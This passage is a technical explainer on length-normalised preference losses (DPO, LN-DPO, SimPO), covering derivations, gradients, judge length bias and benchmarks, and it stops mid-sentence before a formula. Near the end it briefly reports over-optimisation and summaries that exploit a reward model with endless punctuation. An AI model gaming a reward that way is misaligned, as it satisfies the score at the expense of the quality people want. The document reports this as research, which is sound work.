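# Length-normalised preference losses: how DPO, SimPO and APO relate, and what dividing by token count changes

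## Preference pairs, DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference losses are training objectives that adjust a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. They don't need a reward model, a second network trained to score responses. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO scores each response by summing over its tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces one at a time. Length-normalised variants divide this sum by the number of tokens. Two later methods, SimPO (simple preference optimisation) and APO (anchored preference optimisation), start from the same kind of data and change other parts of the loss. SimPO removes the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO uses for comparison, while APO also controls whether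 each individual response's score rises or falls.

Developers use these losses in post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant or a problem solver. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which cover two families of released models, both describe a stage that uses such a loss. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online version, in which the model being trained generates the candidate responses. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues reported in *Limite 1B* (November 2026) that they trained a small mathematics model with length-normalised DPO for one epoch (one pass over the data), after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning.

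### Tokens, fine-tuning and preference pairs

Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, called a policy after the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Each term of the sum is the log of a probability, so it is at most zero, and adding a token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. If every token has probability 0.5, a 20-token response has a log-probability of about −13.9 and a 200-token response has one of about −138.6.

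Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses by raising their log-probability. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main components of current recipes, with DPO typically following SFT. Example responses are expensive because someone has to write good ones. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it is often easier for people to compare two answers than for experts to write one.

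A preference pair records such a comparison as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "losing"). In the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of those on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, each of 170,000 dialogues ends in two model responses and a label for the one that a human preferred. Later datasets often replace the human. For some of the experiments in *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with the ranking model PairRM, and kept the best and the worst. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the label depended on which model wrote the response. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. None of these procedures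 requires the two responses in a pair to have the same length.

### The objective behind DPO

Before DPO, the usual way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the comparisons and then trained the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

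The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy taken before this training, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. This divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and is zero only when the two models are identical. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any on which the reward model was accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

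Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

The next step is to fold the reward into the denominator. The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is positive but does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

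$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normalising sum $Z(x)$, or partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on the policy. The policy therefore affects only the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then normalised.

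A smaller $\beta$ allows the optimal policy to move further from the reference model in favour of higher-reward responses. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1, the optimal policy makes that response about 1.2 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 5$, about 2.7 times with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times with $\beta = 0.1$.

As a recipe for training, the solution is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to estimate well. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

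$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its optimal policy to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

### The loss on pairs

To connect rewards with recorded choices, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

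$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains involves only log-probabilities that a computer can calculate. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the observed choices yields the DPO loss:

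$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset. The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when less probable. At the first step the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

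Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. They also prove that each class of such equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the log-ratio form, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. These results apply to the exact optimum, but a finite dataset usually contains only one pair per prompt and leaves the probabilities of all other responses unconstrained.

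DPO takes little compute in practice. It needs no sampling during training, and because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, with GPT-4 as judge. The experiments used a default $\beta$ of 0.1, and 0.5 for summarisation.

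### What the gradient does

Training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model contributes nothing because it is frozen, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

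The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the implicit rewards already order the pair. At the start of training it is 0.5 for all pairs. If the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 3, the weight is about 0.95, and if the chosen response's is higher by 3, it is about 0.05. Pairs in the wrong order therefore dominate the update and pairs clearly in the right order contribute little, though the weight never reaches zero and the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's lead grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight can make the model's output degenerate.

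The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A pair with rewards of +1 and −1 has a loss of about 0.13, and so does a pair with rewards of −4 and −6, even though the chosen response in the second pair has become much less probable than it was before training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) links the missing $Z(x)$ to likelihood displacement, in which the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall together.

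Length enters because each reward is itself a sum. Written out by token, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-token response then earns a reward of 0.5 and a 400-token response earns 2, although the improvement per token is the same. The reward tends to grow in size with length, but not always. A plain log-probability can only fall or stay level as tokens are added, but the log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls, so its terms can have either sign and may partly cancel. If training has made most tokens less probable, the longer response gets the lower reward. In either case the number of tokens scales the reward, and with it the difference on which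 the loss depends. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes both a standard setting that sums over tokens and a setting taken from the OLMo models that divides each log-ratio by the response's length.

### Judges and benchmarks

Most comparisons of preference losses use another language model as judge, and these judges are themselves biased towards longer text. In the first DPO experiments, GPT-4 with a simple prompt favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than human raters did. It chose the DPO summaries over the PPO ones in 47% of cases, while human raters chose them in 58%. When the prompt also included concision as a criterion, GPT-4's figure rose to 54%.

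AlpacaEval 2 is the chat-quality benchmark cited most often in studies of these losses. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. For each one, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that verbosity easily changes this rate. Asking the baseline model to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the score to 64.3%.

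Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the score would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)\big)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

In this formula $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The $\theta$ terms capture the general quality of the two models, the middle term captures the effect of the length difference, which levels off as the difference grows, and $\gamma_x$ captures the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected score is the average predicted probability with the length term set to zero after fitting. Under the same prompts for brevity and detail, the baseline model's corrected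 scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the evidence for this improvement is moderate (bootstrap p = 0.07).

Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model, trained to obey length limits, had a length-controlled win rate that ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. A gap of a few points between two models that write at different lengths may therefore still be partly due to length.

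*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding, mostly technical prompts selected from Chatbot Arena. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate. The plain win rate has no correction for length, and asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the optional "style control", which adds answer length and formatting to the statistical model, the detailed answers scored 39.8 and the ordinary ones 41.7. Meng and colleagues, like many others who compare preference losses, report the plain win rate, so a higher Arena-Hard score can partly reflect longer answers.

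Some experiments replace the judge with a "gold" reward model, a fixed scorer whose scores are treated as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. For direct preference losses, the gold model can label the training pairs and later score the trained policy's responses, which makes it practical to evaluate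 the policy at many points during training. However, the gold model is itself learned, so any bias toward longer responses that it picked up from its own training data counts as quality in the experiment.

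## What dividing by token count does to the training signal

Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens in its response and leaves the rest of the DPO loss as it was:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Each reward is now $\beta$ times the average log-ratio per token. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) named this loss LN-DPO in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, and they mention that Meng and colleagues added a similar method to their own experiments at about the same time. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss from a modified reinforcement learning problem.

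The count $|y|$ covers only the tokens that enter the log-ratio. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, it includes the end-of-response token but excludes the prompt and padding.

### The gradient, token by token

Write $\bar r_\theta(x,y)$ for the averaged reward, $\beta/|y|$ times the log-ratio. The gradient of LN-DPO is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\bar r_\theta(x,y_l) - \bar r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i}) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,i})\right)\right]$$

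where $\pi_\theta(y_{w,i})$ is short for the probability of the $i$-th chosen token given the prompt and the tokens before it. DPO's gradient has the same form with the summed rewards inside the sigmoid and without the factors $1/|y_w|$ and $1/|y_l|$. In DPO, every token of both responses therefore has the same weight, $\beta$ times the sigmoid. The weights on a 400-token response add up to four times those on a 100-token response, and the longer response tends to dominate the update. In LN-DPO, the weights on each response add up to $\beta$ times the sigmoid whatever its length, so a token in a long response counts for less.

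The same difference appears between pairs. Suppose one pair has two 1,000-token responses, another has two 100-token responses, and the sigmoid is equal for both. The long pair has ten times the total weight of the short pair under DPO, and the same total weight under LN-DPO. If every response in the dataset had exactly $L$ tokens, LN-DPO with coefficient $\beta L$ would be identical to DPO with coefficient $\beta$. Averaging changes the relative weight of examples only where lengths differ. The factor of $L$ also explains why developers use a larger $\beta$ after averaging.

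The size of the update depends on both these weights and how much the gradients of different tokens reinforce or cancel each other. The sum of a response's token gradients grows in proportion to its length if they all point the same way, but only with the square root of its length if they are unrelated. The longer response has more influence under DPO in both cases, but when the gradients are unrelated, four times the tokens gives only about twice the influence.

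*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from how the loss changes with the probability of a whole response. Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, and the loss is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities. DPO therefore pushes the model towards the chosen response when that response is longer, but mostly away from the rejected response when the rejected one is longer, which does not guarantee that the shorter chosen response becomes more likely. The paper attributes models' verbosity to this asymmetry. The token weights explain it more directly, since training changes the model's parameters and not the response probabilities themselves.

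### One pair under both losses

Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 20, or 0.05 per token. The rejected response has 100 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 10, or 0.10 per token. Training has made both more probable than they were under the reference model. The table compares DPO at its common setting of $\beta = 0.1$ with LN-DPO at $\beta = 5$.

| | DPO, β = 0.1 | LN-DPO, β = 5 |
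|---|---|---|
| Reward of the chosen response | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Reward of the rejected response | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Reward difference | +1.0 | −0.25 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Sigmoid factor in the gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Weight on each chosen token | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| Weight on each rejected token | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Total weight on the chosen response | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| Total weight on the rejected response | 2.7 | 2.8 |

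The pair is already in the right order under DPO, with a loss below the starting value of 0.69, but in the wrong order under LN-DPO, with a loss above it. The choice of $\beta$ does not cause this reversal, because $\beta$ scales the difference without changing its sign. With $\beta = 25$, the scaled difference under LN-DPO is −1.25 and the loss is about 1.50.

Which order is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. A summed log-ratio of 20 means that the chosen response is $e^{20}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model, against $e^{10}$ times for the rejected one. The odds of sampling the chosen response instead of the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so by this measure training has moved a long way in the intended direction. LN-DPO instead compares the average change in log-probability per token, which is twice as large for the rejected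 response.

An average also doesn't show which tokens changed. The chosen response might contain 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.20 each and 300 tokens of routine text whose probabilities didn't change in training. Its average would still be 0.05. Unchanged tokens pull the average toward zero but don't affect the sum, so LN-DPO can rank a response low because much of it is routine text.

Dividing by token count also changes how the loss trains the model to stop, because the end marker gets the same weight as every other token in its response. In this pair, the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, so LN-DPO pushes down the log-probability of stopping after the rejected response four times as strongly as it pushes up the log-probability of stopping after the chosen one. DPO weights the two equally. Averaging therefore doesn't favour short answers on every pair.

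*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) equalises the two sides by sampling instead of averaging. The longer response contributes only a random sample of its tokens, as many as the shorter response has. In this example, that would be 100 of the chosen response's 400 tokens, with an expected summed log-ratio of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward difference would be about −0.5, so sampling also reverses the order.

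### Whether the reference model already corrects for length

Some researchers think DPO already contains a length correction, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Meng and colleagues write that the log-ratio can implicitly counteract length bias, and they found that average log-likelihood increased less with length after DPO than after training on summed log-probabilities alone. Ahrabian and colleagues agree that the reference model normalises implicitly, but say that the variance of the reward still increases with response length. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists DPO as a method without length normalisation.

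Separating a reward's starting level from its later growth resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1. A 400-token response then has a total log-probability of −400, and a 100-token response has −100. Without a reference model and with $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen response of 400 tokens would start training with a reward 30 points below that of a rejected response of 100 tokens. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes this gap because both rewards then start at zero.

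The frozen reference model can affect the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient, but the bracket still contains one full-weight term for every token. If every token's log-ratio rises by the same amount, the longer response's reward therefore still increases more.

The point about variance can be made precise under a simple assumption. Let the token log-ratios be independent, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Then

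$$\mathrm{mean}\Big(\sum_i \ell_i\Big) = |y|\,\mu, \qquad \mathrm{var}\Big(\sum_i \ell_i\Big) = |y|\,s^2, \qquad \mathrm{mean}(\bar\ell) = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{var}(\bar\ell) = \frac{s^2}{|y|}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-ratio of token $i$ and $\bar\ell$ is their average. The sum spreads out as responses get longer, as Ahrabian and colleagues say. But the average becomes more concentrated. With $s = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the sum is 5 for 100 tokens and 10 for 400, while that of the average is 0.05 and 0.025. Averaging removes the effect of length on a shared drift $\mu$, but it overcorrects for independent noise, for which dividing by the square root of the length would be enough. LN-DPO's rewards are then noisiest for the shortest responses. Real token log-ratios are not independent, and the more strongly they move together, the closer the right divisor comes to $|y|$.

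### The match with generation

Meng and colleagues justify averaging by how language models are used. The reference model plays no part in generating text after training, so they want the training reward to agree with a quantity that matters at generation, the average log-likelihood $\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and ranks them as it goes, commonly uses this average, and so do multiple-choice tests that score each option by its likelihood.

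*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports that DPO's reward often ranks a pair of responses differently from their average log-likelihood per token. Among the training pairs on which a DPO-trained model gave the chosen response the higher reward, almost half had a chosen response with the lower average log-likelihood. SimPO uses this average, multiplied by $\beta$, as the reward, so the two rankings always agree.

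The argument is weaker for models that sample each token from their predicted distribution, because the chance of a complete response then depends on the sum of its log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer probability 0.8 and a ten-token answer probability 0.2. Their average log-probabilities are about −0.22 and −0.16, so the average ranks the ten-token answer first, although the model produces the one-token answer four times as often. Meng and colleagues sampled responses for AlpacaEval 2 and used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, for Arena-Hard. Neither procedure ranks complete responses by average log-likelihood.

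The argument doesn't lead to LN-DPO either, because an average log-ratio still contains the reference model. A chosen response can therefore have the higher LN-DPO reward but the lower average log-likelihood. To match the generation score, a loss has to drop the reference model as well as divide by length. The argument does show why averaging is particularly important for a loss without a reference model. Summed log-probabilities put longer responses at a disadvantage from the start, and when the chosen response is longer, the loss can fall only if the model inflates the probabilities of long sequences. Meng and colleagues warn that this can lead to degenerate text.

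### The averaging operator

Grinsztajn and colleagues note that the loss for supervised fine-tuning averages over tokens, while the losses of RLHF and DPO use the log-probability of the whole response. They argue that it is not obvious where an average should go in DPO's loss, because the loss is not linear in that log-probability. However, fine-tuning gives tokens the same weights as LN-DPO only if the loss is averaged within each response before it is averaged across the batch. If all the tokens in a batch are averaged together, each token has equal weight and a long example counts for more, as in DPO.

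Their derivation uses an operator $F$ that turns a policy into another policy. It replaces the probability of each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities and then normalises:

$$(F\pi)(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z_{\pi,F}(x)}$$

A second operator, $T_R$, stands for the usual RLHF solution, which reweights each probability by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$ for a reward $R$. The ordinary optimal policy is $T_R\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Grinsztajn and colleagues propose

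$$\tilde\pi_R = F^{-1}\, T_R\, F\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

In words, they length-normalise the reference model, solve the reinforcement learning problem around the result, and then undo the normalisation. Applying $F$ to both sides gives $F\tilde\pi_R = T_R F\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, or written out with $\pi$ for the solution,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z_1(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z_2(x)} \cdot \frac{\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z_3(x)}$$

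Taking logarithms and solving for the reward yields

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{Z_2(x)\,Z_3(x)}{Z_1(x)}$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, as in DPO. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the LN-DPO loss. The same steps work for other losses on the reward difference, such as IPO (identity preference optimisation), which replaces the logistic function with a squared error.

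The algebra is correct, but it solves a different problem from the one behind DPO. The operator $T_R$ finds the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence for responses drawn from the length-normalised policy $F\pi$. Nobody generates text from that policy, and it can differ greatly from the original. For example, suppose a toy model chooses at each step between two words and an end marker, each with probability 1/3. Every response then has a geometric-mean token probability of 1/3, whatever its length. There are 1,024 ten-word responses and one empty response, so $F$ makes the ten-word responses together 1,024 times as likely as the empty one. In the original model, they are about 1/58 as likely. $F$ is defined only if responses have a maximum length, because otherwise the normalising sum is infinite.

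The way back from $F\pi$ also needs care. Grinsztajn and colleagues describe $F^{-1}\pi$ as proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)^{|y|}$. For responses of different lengths, one common factor is not enough, and the normalising constant must itself be raised to the power $|y|$. The loss is unaffected, because its derivation never uses the explicit inverse. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) works out the corrected form for a preference loss on average log-probabilities without a reference model. Adding the reference model gives, for LN-DPO,

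$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|}{\beta}\big(R(x,y) + \kappa(x)\big)\right)$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Length reappears in the policy, whose formula is the ordinary RLHF optimum for a total reward of $|y|\,(R + \kappa)$. Take two responses of equal length and equal reference probability whose rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, the optimal policy makes the better one about 7 times as likely if both have 100 tokens, and about 3,000 times as likely if both have 400. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would make it about 2.7 times as likely at either length. If the lengths differ, the response with the higher reward can even have the lower probability, as *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* points out for its own loss.

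A similar trade-off appears when developers penalise divergence directly. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which covers training a model to stay close to a teacher, shows that a penalty summed over tokens has an effective strength of $\beta$ times the length and can favour short outputs. Averaging over tokens removes the dependence on length and makes $\beta$ easier to tune, but it also lets a long response diverge further in total for the same penalty.

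Grinsztajn and colleagues tested averaging on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama 2 7B. They trained a reward model on human preferences and used it both to relabel the pairs and to score the summaries. DPO did best with $\beta = 0.1$ and its averaged version with $\beta = 3$. At these settings, the averaged version's reward rose more slowly than DPO's, exceeded it for a time, and then settled at a similar level. Its summaries were shorter than DPO's at first and longer by the end of the second epoch. All the methods eventually produced summaries that exploited the reward model, and the averaged ones did so more clearly, with endless punctuation at the end. When the researchers kept only the first one and a half epochs, averaging gave higher rewards at a given length for both DPO and IPO.

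This result modestly supports averaging, but only on one task and with early stopping. The reward model matched about 72% of human preferences on held-out pairs, so some of the gain may reflect its errors. The endless punctuation also shows that weighting responses equally does not by itself keep a model from writing too much.

### Judges that reward length

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a justification based on the bias of language-model judges towards longer text. Citing earlier evidence that some models' rewards grow linearly with length, Malladi assumes that

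$$r_{\mathrm{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\, r^\star(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the judge's reward and $r^\star$ is the quality per token that the developer wants. Setting $r^\star(x,y) = \log\pi^\star(y \mid x)/|y|$ for the desired policy $\pi^\star$, and putting the difference in $r^\star$ into a sigmoid, gives SimPO's loss without its margin and with $\beta = 1$. Malladi says plainly that this argument was worked backwards from the idea of length normalisation and calls it hand-wavy. There is no reason, the essay adds, to expect $r^\star$ to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

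Substituting one equation into the other gives $r_{\mathrm{LM}} = \log\pi^\star$, a summed log-probability, which usually falls as a response gets longer. This also conflicts with the argument's starting premise that the judge's reward rises with length. If the labels followed $r_{\mathrm{LM}}$ through a Bradley–Terry model, the matching loss would use that sum rather than the average.

Averaging also leaves the labels unchanged, which matters more in practice. Suppose a judge's reward is 4 for a 400-token response and 3 for a 100-token one. Quality per token is then 0.01 for the long response and 0.03 for the short one, so under Malladi's assumption the judge has picked the wrong response. LN-DPO still trains the model to prefer the long response. It may even do so more strongly than DPO, as in the 400-token example, because it doesn't count the chosen response's length in its favour.

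Averaging removes one easy way to fit a label biased towards the longer response. Under DPO, a small uniform rise in every token's log-ratio increases the longer response's reward more than the shorter one's. Under LN-DPO, the same rise increases both rewards equally, so training has to rely on some other difference between the responses. That difference may be quality, but it can also be a feature common in longer responses, such as a long introduction or a closing summary.

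Malladi also connects averaging with average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step in tasks that may never end. A language model can likewise assign some probability to responses that never stop, and the sum $Z(x)$ in DPO's derivation may not exist unless length is bounded or reward decays with length. Averaging keeps the score of a very long response from growing without limit, but it does not make the model stop.

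### Objections to the average

Dividing a response's log-probability by its token count is equivalent to raising its probability to the power $1/|y|$. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the result is "no longer a strict probability measure", but use it because it often improves numerical stability. Im and colleagues normalise for a related reason. Their variant of DPO includes a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two responses close to its starting value. Response probabilities shrink exponentially with length, so small changes per token can have large effects. For example, raising the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.01 multiplies the response's probability by about 148. Im and colleagues therefore compute the penalty from length-normalised probabilities.

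The Bradley–Terry model accepts any real number as a score, so this objection matters less for the loss itself than for how the reward difference is interpreted. When two responses differ in length, LN-DPO's reward difference no longer describes how their relative odds have changed, as DPO's does.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that averaging maximises reward per token, while the RLHF objective is to maximise the total reward of the response. Unlike DPO, their method, AttentionPO, weights tokens unequally. It has the model judge the two responses and gives more weight to the tokens the model attends to while judging, but it keeps each response's total weight equal to its length.

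Removing that factor of length from AttentionPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate, lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.1% to 44.6%. It also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that a language model grades from 1 to 10, from 7.19 to 6.79. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7%, but the length-controlled win rate rose from 60.8% to 62.0%.

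Huang and colleagues say only that losing the total reward may explain the results. The plain Arena-Hard score favours long answers, and the one score with a length correction went up, so the results could also be due to the model writing shorter answers. The experiment tests averaging in a loss that weights tokens unequally, so it doesn't show that LN-DPO would do worse than DPO.

The last difficulty is that averaged rewards depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because the same answer can have different token counts under different tokenisers. If a new tokeniser doubles both counts in a pair and the summed log-ratios stay the same, the averaged rewards halve, and a larger $\beta$ can make up for it. If the two counts change by different factors, the order of the rewards can change. Suppose another tokeniser encodes the 400-token response from the table in 200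 tokens but still needs 100 for the rejected one, perhaps because only one of them contains code. If the summed log-ratios remain 20 and 10, both averages are 0.10. The reward difference under LN-DPO then moves from −0.25 to zero, while DPO's stays at +1.0.

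## One formula with a relative and an absolute term

Like DPO's, LN-DPO's loss stays the same if both rewards fall by the same amount. *SLIME* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of margin-based losses, because they can widen the gap between the two responses at the expense of the quality of the generated text. One remedy is to add a second term that depends on the level of each reward. The *LFM2 Technical Report*, in which the company Liquid AI describes small models for phones and laptops, puts both terms in one formula:

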